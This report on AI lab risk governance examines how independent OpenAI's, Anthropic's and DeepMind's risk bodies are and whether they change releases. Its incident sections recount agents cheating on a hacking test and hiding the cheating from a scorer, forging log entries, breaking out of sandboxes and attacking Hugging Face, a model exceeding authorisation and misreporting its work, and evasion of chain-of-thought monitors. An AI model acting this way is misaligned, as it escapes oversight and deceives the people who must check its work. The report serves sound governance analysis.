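Frequent false alarms can still make the system less safe. Staff who are repeatedly woken by them may start dismissing alerts too quickly or push for less sensitive monitors. OpenAI has been adjusting the long-running agent's safeguards, which were deliberately cautious at first, to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and says it is not weakening them. Outsiders could check that claim more easily if the company published how many severe alerts it receives, how many prove false and how often its responders pause the work.

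## How independent are these bodies of product teams?

Most risk bodies at AI laboratories answer to the executives responsible for building and selling the models. The main exception is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board and can stop a release. However, its part-time members depend largely on the company's staff for information. Outside assessors can check some of that information, but so far OpenAI has had a lot of influence over what they see.

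A reviewer of AI agents needs some independence from research teams as well as product teams, because researchers run the training and tests in which OpenAI's agents broke out.

### Seven tests of independence

Suppose a reviewer thinks the imaginary coding agent is unsafe to launch. Her position is weak if her manager is also in charge of the launch, or if the people she criticises can remove her. She needs a budget for her own tests and access to the logs from everyone else's tests. If her bonus depends on the launch, she loses money by objecting. Even with all of this in her favour, executives can ignore her unless she has the authority to stop the launch or the right to publish her objection.

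The table applies these tests to four bodies, using the 2025 policies for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Unknown" means that the policies and reports described so far do not give a clear answer, though the company may have given one elsewhere.

| Test | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council |
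|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Advises the chief executive or a designate | Part of the nonprofit's board | Decides with the chief executive; board and Trust see the decision | Unknown; two senior employees chaired it in 2025 |
| Appointment and dismissal | Chief executive or designate appoints for one year; dismissal unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Budget | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
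| Access to information | Receives test results and can ask for more tests | Receives regular reports and can demand others | Sees the evidence on capabilities and safeguards | May receive response plans |
| Pay tied to launches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stop authority | None; it recommends | Can halt a release; power over training unclear | Shared with the chief executive | Unknown |
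| Right to publish | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Safety Advisory Group does badly on the tests of independence that have known answers. A member who wants a second term has a reason to please the chief executive, whose plans the group is supposed to question. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that the rotating leadership was meant to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". That is a fair reason for rotation, but a single longer term without reappointment would also provide fresh perspectives and give members less reason to please the chief executive.

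Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). She may have handed over the chair well before that.

Anthropic's officer, Jared Kaplan, is a co-founder, so he is probably harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. He also presumably has a great deal of money and reputation tied up in the company's success. The chief operating officer was one of the two chairs of Google DeepMind's council, which gives the council seniority but little distance from management.

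The unknown cells on pay would be among the easiest to fill, because a laboratory could state whether its reviewers' bonuses depend on launch targets. Removing shares from reviewers' pay would be harder, because most specialists would be reluctant to take a safety job that paid much less than a research job at the same company. A company could still keep launch targets out of reviewers' bonuses and let the board set their pay.

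### Three lines of defence

Large companies, especially banks, often organise this kind of separation with the "three lines of defence" model. The first line is the people who take risks in their daily work, which at an AI laboratory means the researchers who train an agent and the product managers who launch it. The second line is the risk and compliance staff who set limits for the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the first two are doing their jobs. They report to the board so that senior managers cannot easily suppress their findings.

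OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs roughly in the second line, although some of its members may also do first-line work. The Safety and Security Committee is the kind of board body that would receive an auditor's findings, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has internal auditors who examine its safety work as well as its accounts.

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, argued for such auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He wrote that they could find risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He thought AI developers should adopt the established practice of internal auditing before inventing new ones, even if it proved insufficient.

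The Hugging Face incident shows what this might look like. In June, an auditor with no special insight into the model could have picked a sample of OpenAI's tests and asked which ones had chain-of-thought monitors. The auditor would have learned that a test of the models' hacking skills had none, and could have told the board before the break-in.

Schuett also acknowledged that audits slow people down, that senior managers may gain influence over the auditors, and that the arrangement depends on the auditors being able to recognise a bad practice.

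The usual objection to independence is that reviewers who work apart from product teams have less technical knowledge. An auditor who has never trained a model may accept a poor explanation from an engineer who has. Methods at AI laboratories also change within months, so even a former researcher's knowledge goes out of date quickly.

Many of an auditor's questions are easier than the ones researchers face. A careful outsider can use records and interviews to find out who approved the restart of the tests on July 7, and whether that person had seen the warnings from May and June. For harder questions, the auditor can borrow an engineer from a team that had no part in the work, while keeping control of what goes to the board. A specialist can even work among the researchers every day, as long as someone else decides the specialist's pay and promotion.

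This reply works well for failures of procedure and communication, which were a large part of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026. It is less convincing on whether a new model is dangerous, because the people who know the most about the model are usually the ones who built it, and an engineer borrowed for the taskforce has to go back to working with them afterwards.

### Who took over safety and security in March 2026?

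A few months before the break-in, OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to the people they oversee. In March 2026, Sam Altman told employees that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams, according to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*. He wanted to concentrate on supply chains, data centres and raising capital. The safety team reportedly moved into the research organisation and the security team into scaling, which expands the company's computing capacity.

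Later reporting supports the first of these moves better than the second. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relayed a Wired report on a July memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research whose job grew to include safety. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly", which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

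His argument has merit. A safety specialist who hears about a risky test while colleagues are planning it can ask for a better sandbox, whereas a reviewer in another department might not hear about the test until it has gone wrong. The move also does not by itself put safety staff under the people who sell ChatGPT, since research is not the same as product.

If the specialist wants to delay a test and the research managers refuse, she has to appeal above her own managers to reach someone who is not responsible for research. That appeal passed through fewer managers when the safety team reported to the chief executive. In the terms of the three lines model, OpenAI has moved second-line staff into the first line, so it matters more who remains outside the first line. That is hard to judge because it is disputed whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team.

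The security team may be in a more awkward position. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Altman was not closely involved. In July, Brockman also took permanent charge of the ChatGPT product business, according to a CNBC report relayed by PYMNTS.

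If both accounts are right, the executive responsible for OpenAI's most profitable products also helps decide on security measures that could delay them. Having one person in both roles can settle disagreements quickly, and nothing in these reports proves that Brockman favoured the products. But this is the most direct overlap between product and risk in OpenAI's known structure, and a company that wanted to show its risk decisions were independent would probably start by separating the two jobs.

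The March reorganisation came before the break-in but may not have caused it. OpenAI's staff might have missed the same warnings under the old structure.

### What staff say about launch pressure

Complaints about launch pressure at OpenAI predate the reorganisation. In October 2024, Fortune reported friction between teams meant to prevent dangerous uses and teams trying to get products to market. Its sources said relentless pressure to introduce GPT-4o and o1 had strained the research and safety teams.

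The most specific allegation concerns the 2026 tests. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel and colleagues, The New York Times, 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

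This is better evidence than most anonymous criticism because the newspaper saw messages from the time, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the employees. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary published with the article.

If the account is accurate, a warning about monitoring reached the company's top leaders, who weighed it against a release date, so better escalation would not have helped. The employees needed someone to turn to who was not responsible for the schedule, such as an internal auditor or the Safety and Security Committee.

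A later complaint came from David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. He resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. He argued that looking for problems and improving guardrails in response, as OpenAI does, "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's job gave him a good view of launches, but his essay criticizes the company's general approach and doesn't establish that managers overruled a particular safety finding.

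### The three dismissals

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident, and Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story to the press and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and that Wang, whose access to an executive's inbox the IT department had failed to remove, had accidentally opened a sensitive email there and told the executive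 within minutes.

This is the researchers' account. A laboratory has to protect its secrets and may have evidence it cannot publish. But the dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right about all three. Employees who work with outside evaluators have to share information, and they will share less if the limits are unclear and they could lose their jobs for crossing them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which seems sensible whoever was at fault.

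### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, making the complaint about its culture a legal claim. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

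California accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law and of creating a public nuisance by putting public safety at risk, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, which draws on Reuters. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

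OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the incident, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. On September 16, OpenAI had published its framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

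Pusateri is right that other laboratories had break-ins. This weakens the idea that OpenAI's culture explains everything, but it does not refute the accusation that OpenAI knowingly took risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Frenkel and colleagues that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, and blamed poor security and sloppy training practices.

The allegation that the attack was foreseeable fits the newspaper's account of the two employees' emails, but the two may share sources, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal documents, those documents could show what executives knew and whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about it. Bonta's office has a particular interest in the committee because it negotiated the 2025 agreement on the committee's powers.

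### What METR and Redwood found

Until recently, outsiders mostly examined models instead of the companies that made them. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups looked at dangers such as deception and offensive hacking. These tests can show what a model can do, but not whether executives listened to the people who were worried about it.

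METR came closer to examining companies with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating laboratories gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they monitored those models. The laboratories also approved which private information METR could disclose.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the Hugging Face investigation, the first close look at one incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning.

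They added a good deal to OpenAI's account. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within about four hours. But they had read the research paper on the test and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some volunteered to end their own runs early to show the others how the scorer worked. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn more about the scorer.

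Agents also learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. The investigators found such false entries in more than 96 records, over 7% of the total. The examples they saw were harmless tests and easy to spot, but the finding is important for any risk body that relies on such records.

The investigators were independent in some useful ways. They took no payment, although OpenAI covered the cost of running the AI models they used, which they put at about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators published on the same day as OpenAI, without having seen the company's report beforehand.

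The investigation also had significant limits. The agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all the data came from July 7 to 13. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the quality of the company's own inquiry. They also could not run the main model themselves, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, reportedly for its own researchers too.

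The three investigators were also short of time. Even if all of them had been there on all six days, each would have had to read about 72 records a day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In one case, an analysis agent failed to point out that another agent had misleadingly labelled a malicious code change.

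The investigation is good evidence about the agents but says very little about OpenAI's management. The investigators could not ask who accepted the advice of June 27 or who approved the restart on July 7. The Decoder reported that, about a month before publishing its findings, METR had called for companies to systematically log misbehaviour by agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

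### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI then let assessors stay longer. It announced its agreements with the four organisations on the day California sued, and described them as the first phase of a longer programme.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, after possible redactions |
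| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unknown | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unknown | Findings, after possible redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI |

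The assessors can get some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). OpenAI said in its announcement that this would help them uncover failures the company had not anticipated. Apollo, for example, will test whether a model's written reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its developers. OpenAI's monitors depend on that reasoning.

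METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR had said in October that assessors should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. For a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, METR and OpenAI still had to agree on what it would cover.

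**Staff interviews.** OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is a serious restriction on learning about launch pressure, because an employee with a complaint about management may not want management to know about the meeting.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering.

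These terms are better than a plain veto because readers would at least learn that something was missing. But the right to describe a disagreement is weaker than having a neutral person settle it, and readers cannot judge evidence that OpenAI has removed.

Goodfire has the most obvious conflict of interest, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and looks a lot like consulting. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. This suggests that the two companies are close but that Goodfire values its independence.

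Apollo has worked with OpenAI's models for years. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, the month that model took part in the break-in. Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, was also a founding member of Apollo. Such experience makes an assessor quicker and better informed, but it also gives the assessor a working relationship to lose. All four organisations will want OpenAI to invite them back, and a harsh report could make that less likely even if no money changes hands.

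### Is the access too narrow?

Critics say the agreements offer much less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Both comments appear in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report.

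Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessor's team, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and Korbak and Balesni have their own quarrel with the company, but the published terms support much of what all three say.

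OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to employees beyond those already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's point that the programme is a first attempt is reasonable. Letting outsiders read every Slack message would expose trade secrets and private conversations that have nothing to do with safety. But Altman promised employee-level access without these qualifications, and the agreements do not provide it. Other missing forms of access may matter more than full access to Slack. An assessor who could interview any employee in confidence and read the messages about one decision would learn more about OpenAI's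 risk bodies than one with a copy of every model.

thezvi made the most relevant criticism here, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The planned second stage with Transluce comes closest. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, so Transluce might be able to see whether a bad result changed anyone's mind. US legislators are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, but even that might not cover how a company makes its decisions.

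Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On paper, Anthropic's commitment is wider than the programme OpenAI has started, but less is known about the terms of Anthropic's commitment. Altman's promise also sounded wide until OpenAI published the details. To compare the two programmes fairly, outsiders would need to know whether Anthropic lets assessors choose whom they interview, and who makes the final decision on what they publish.

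## Do these bodies change release decisions?

Safety tests have almost certainly changed at least one of OpenAI's release decisions. In September 2026, the company shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its safety team found that the model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. It is much harder to show that a committee such as the Safety Advisory Group caused a change, because OpenAI rarely names one when it announces a delay, restriction or pause. Anthropic and Meta have also delayed work, but even less is known about who advised those delays.

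### What counts as influence?

A risk body influences a release when the company does something it would not have done without the body's advice. A convincing case needs:

- a record, made before the decision, of what the body recommended;
- a decision that differs from the company's earlier plan;
- no better explanation, such as a legal duty, a competitor's launch, the cost of running the model or its weak performance.

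Few public cases have all of these. Companies change their plans for many reasons, so a cancelled launch doesn't by itself show that anyone's advice mattered. A recommendation to launch is also weak evidence of influence, because executives usually want to launch anyway.

### A toy example

Advice can have influence even if the company launches anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how.

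Suppose releasing the imaginary coding agent would bring the company a benefit of 1, and an accident would cause it a loss of 50. The expected loss is 50 times the probability of an accident, so release is worthwhile if that probability is below 2%.

Executives first estimate the risk at 0.5%, which gives an expected loss of 0.25 and a net benefit of 0.75. The company's advisers then discover a flaw and convince everyone that the risk is really 1.5%. The executives still launch, because the net benefit has fallen to 0.25 but is still positive. If the advisers had shown that the risk was 3%, the expected loss would have been 1.5, which is more than the benefit of 1, and the executives would have cancelled the launch.

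The result also depends on who bears the losses from an accident. If outsiders would bear half of them, a company that considers only its own losses will launch at any risk below 4%, so the 3% finding would not stop it.

Now suppose a committee can veto any release with an accident risk above 1%. If the risk is 1.5%, the committee stops the launch even though the executives want it. The same finding did not change the decision when the committee could only advise.

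A veto can also change a release even if the committee never uses it. Suppose the executives could reduce the risk from 1.5% to 0.8% with a safeguard that lowers the launch's benefit by 0.4 through delay and staff time. Without a veto, they wouldn't add it, because their net benefit would fall from 0.25 to 0.2. If the committee would veto the launch at 1.5% but not at 0.8%, the executives have to choose between 0.2 and no launch, so they add the safeguard before the review. The committee then approves the launch. An outsider who saw only the approval might conclude that the committee had no effect, although the executives added the safeguard because of its veto.

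Executives usually have options besides launching and cancelling. Suppose they could limit the release to vetted customers, which would bring a benefit of 0.8 and a third of the risk.

| Risk under a full release | Net benefit of full release | Net benefit of limited release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.72 | Full release |
| 1.5% | 0.25 | 0.55 | Limited release |
| 3% | -0.50 | 0.30 | Limited release |

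With this option, the 1.5% finding does change the decision, and even the 3% finding no longer leads to a cancellation. This suggests that advisers without a veto will more often get a restriction than a cancellation.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 and use in ChatGPT and Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, attributed the decision to test results. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions.

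This case comes closest to meeting the test of influence. OpenAI dropped a release plan that had a target month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the company's safety team found the problems. Weak performance is an unlikely explanation, because Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks.

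OpenAI may have had other reasons to hold the model back. An agent that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a product manager might have made the same decision. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny because it had disclosed three days earlier that its agents had probed US government websites. And it had another model ready, so it could shelve the larger one and still have something new to sell. It released that model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on September 29, advertising "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price.

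OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol but shelved the model that had failed its tests, which also suggests that the test results mattered and that the company wasn't simply responding to scrutiny. If bad publicity had been the main reason, it would probably have held back both models.

The case has no recorded recommendation. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and communicating with users. Jain also described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from doing unauthorised things. But the press reports do not identify who proposed shelving the model, who made the final decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed it. The safety team is a risk body in the broad sense, so it deserves some credit, but there is no basis for crediting a committee.

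OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned an October launch, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model, depending on the intended date.

The successor did not clearly solve the problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI may still have fixed the worst faults, because it compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with the model it shelved. But it released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting known obstacles, less than two months after shelving another partly for misreporting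 its work. To judge whether OpenAI improved the model enough or relaxed its standard, outsiders would need the shelved and released models' scores on the same tests.

### An outside tester changes a safeguard

A smaller change to GPT-6.2 Astra is better documented. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined the model before launch and published the dates of its work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

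SecureBio received access on October 26. One of its tests contained requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. SecureBio ran this test on an early version of the model with the separate biological filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse. The model rarely refused. Earlier models had done better in similar conditions.

SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. After the change, the model refused every request on that test, even without the filters.

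Unlike the GPT-6.1 Astra case, this one has a named tester, a dated finding and a change that followed within a week. OpenAI's own staff may have noticed the same problem, but SecureBio's report is a plausible cause of the change. The change probably had only a modest effect on customers, because every version with the full production safeguards had refused the requests from the start. It gave OpenAI a second layer of protection in case the filters failed, and there is no sign that it delayed the launch.

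SecureBio is an outside organization, so the case shows only that OpenAI will act on a specific safety finding shortly before a launch. The finding may have been easy to accept because it came with a clear test and a manageable remedy. A committee's request for a month's delay because it feels uneasy about a model would be harder to accept.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI slowed development of the original GPT-6 Astra until it had suitable safeguards, after announcing on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the Preparedness Framework required this. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber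 concerns.

In a similar earlier case, OpenAI tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top biological threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber capabilities.

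It is hard to say how long the concerns delayed the launch, because OpenAI had not announced a date. The restriction is easier to see, and OpenAI's written policy probably had some effect on it. OpenAI had defined Critical before it built Astra, so carrying on as normal would have been embarrassing once it had evidence that the model might qualify. The Safety Advisory Group might have this kind of influence through the thresholds it helps to apply, though OpenAI did not mention the group when it announced the restriction.

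Commercial reasons could also partly explain the restriction. OpenAI was courting customers who wanted to use its models to prevent cyberattacks, and it saw these sales as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026). Offering the strongest tools only to approved security customers reduces misuse, but it also gives those customers a reason to sign up. Both motives are reasons to restrict access, so we can't tell from the restriction alone which was stronger.

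Some worrying findings did not prevent the release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra beforehand in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that Astra completed an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some cases, Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and did it anyway.

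OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the institute's alignment tests, so the company had at least some of the results by launch day. Launching was not necessarily reckless, because the institute had tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. As in the toy example, a finding can raise the estimated risk but not enough to stop a launch, especially when the company thinks its safeguards will reduce it.

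The restriction on advanced cyber work has since loosened a little. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers in its programme for advanced security work.

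When OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale twelve days later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* claimed that it had comparable cyber capabilities and was available to anyone. Without safeguards that keep ordinary customers from using those capabilities, the restriction would mean little. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new models, but it also found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and adjusted them in response. The restriction's effectiveness therefore depends on how well those adjustments work.

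### OpenAI's two training pauses

A training pause affects releases indirectly, by delaying models the company could launch later. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were responses to incidents, so it is difficult to separate a risk body's influence from the obvious need to fix what had broken.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each research workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

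OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28 and launched Astra six days later. The pause gave staff time to improve monitoring and security. OpenAI would have had to secure its research cluster even without a safety committee, because its own agents had just taken control of a machine there. The Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the incident review, but OpenAI did not attribute the pause to the committee's advice.

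The 11-day pause in September followed the escape through DNS on September 20. The escape did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra, so it was separate from the problem that led OpenAI to shelve that model. According to Mint, OpenAI stopped the affected training run about two and a half hours after its monitors raised the alarm, before the wider pause began.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses, cut off internet access and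 resumed training on October 1.

This is good evidence that the pause was useful, but weaker evidence that the repairs were sufficient, because OpenAI decided for itself when to resume and told the public three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported on a pilot review earlier in the year, in which METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

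OpenAI also kept releasing models during the September pause. It introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days after the escape, and GPT-6.1 Sol two days before training resumed. These models were already finished, and OpenAI may have had good reason to think them safe. Still, people who saw headlines about the pause might have assumed that launches had stopped too.

Competition does not explain either pause well, because a laboratory that stops work while its rivals continue puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI later said the pause had done this, and that it had made the decision without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom, a Greek outlet relaying TechCrunch. OpenAI was arguing for common safety standards at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage. Even so, a pause is more convincing when it sets the laboratory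 back, and 25 days of paused training across the two episodes would have been expensive for any laboratory.

Pauses may become a more routine part of development. According to ITHome, OpenAI said in its November overview that requiring safety cases during training slows its releases but gives it more confidence. If this is right, risk reviews now affect the timing of most of OpenAI's strongest models, not just the ones that fail. OpenAI did not say how long the delays were or give an example of a delayed launch.

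### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks in the summer of 2026. It also halted outside cyber evaluations. The company described both steps in an August 31 post about improving its alignment and security, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations. As with OpenAI's August pause, the break-ins are enough to explain why a company would stop to check its tests.

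Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models. It said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom. The brief report gives neither Anthropic's reason nor any recommendation behind the delay, so the delay cannot be credited to the Responsible Scaling Officer or anyone else. A delay of this length that no accident prompted could be a better sign of internal caution than a pause after a break-in, but a company may also start a training run late because it is waiting for chips or wants to improve its data.

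Anthropic stayed in the market despite the delay. By mid-November, OpenAI was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But a delay in pretraining mostly affects models due out months later, so its effect on releases may not be visible yet.

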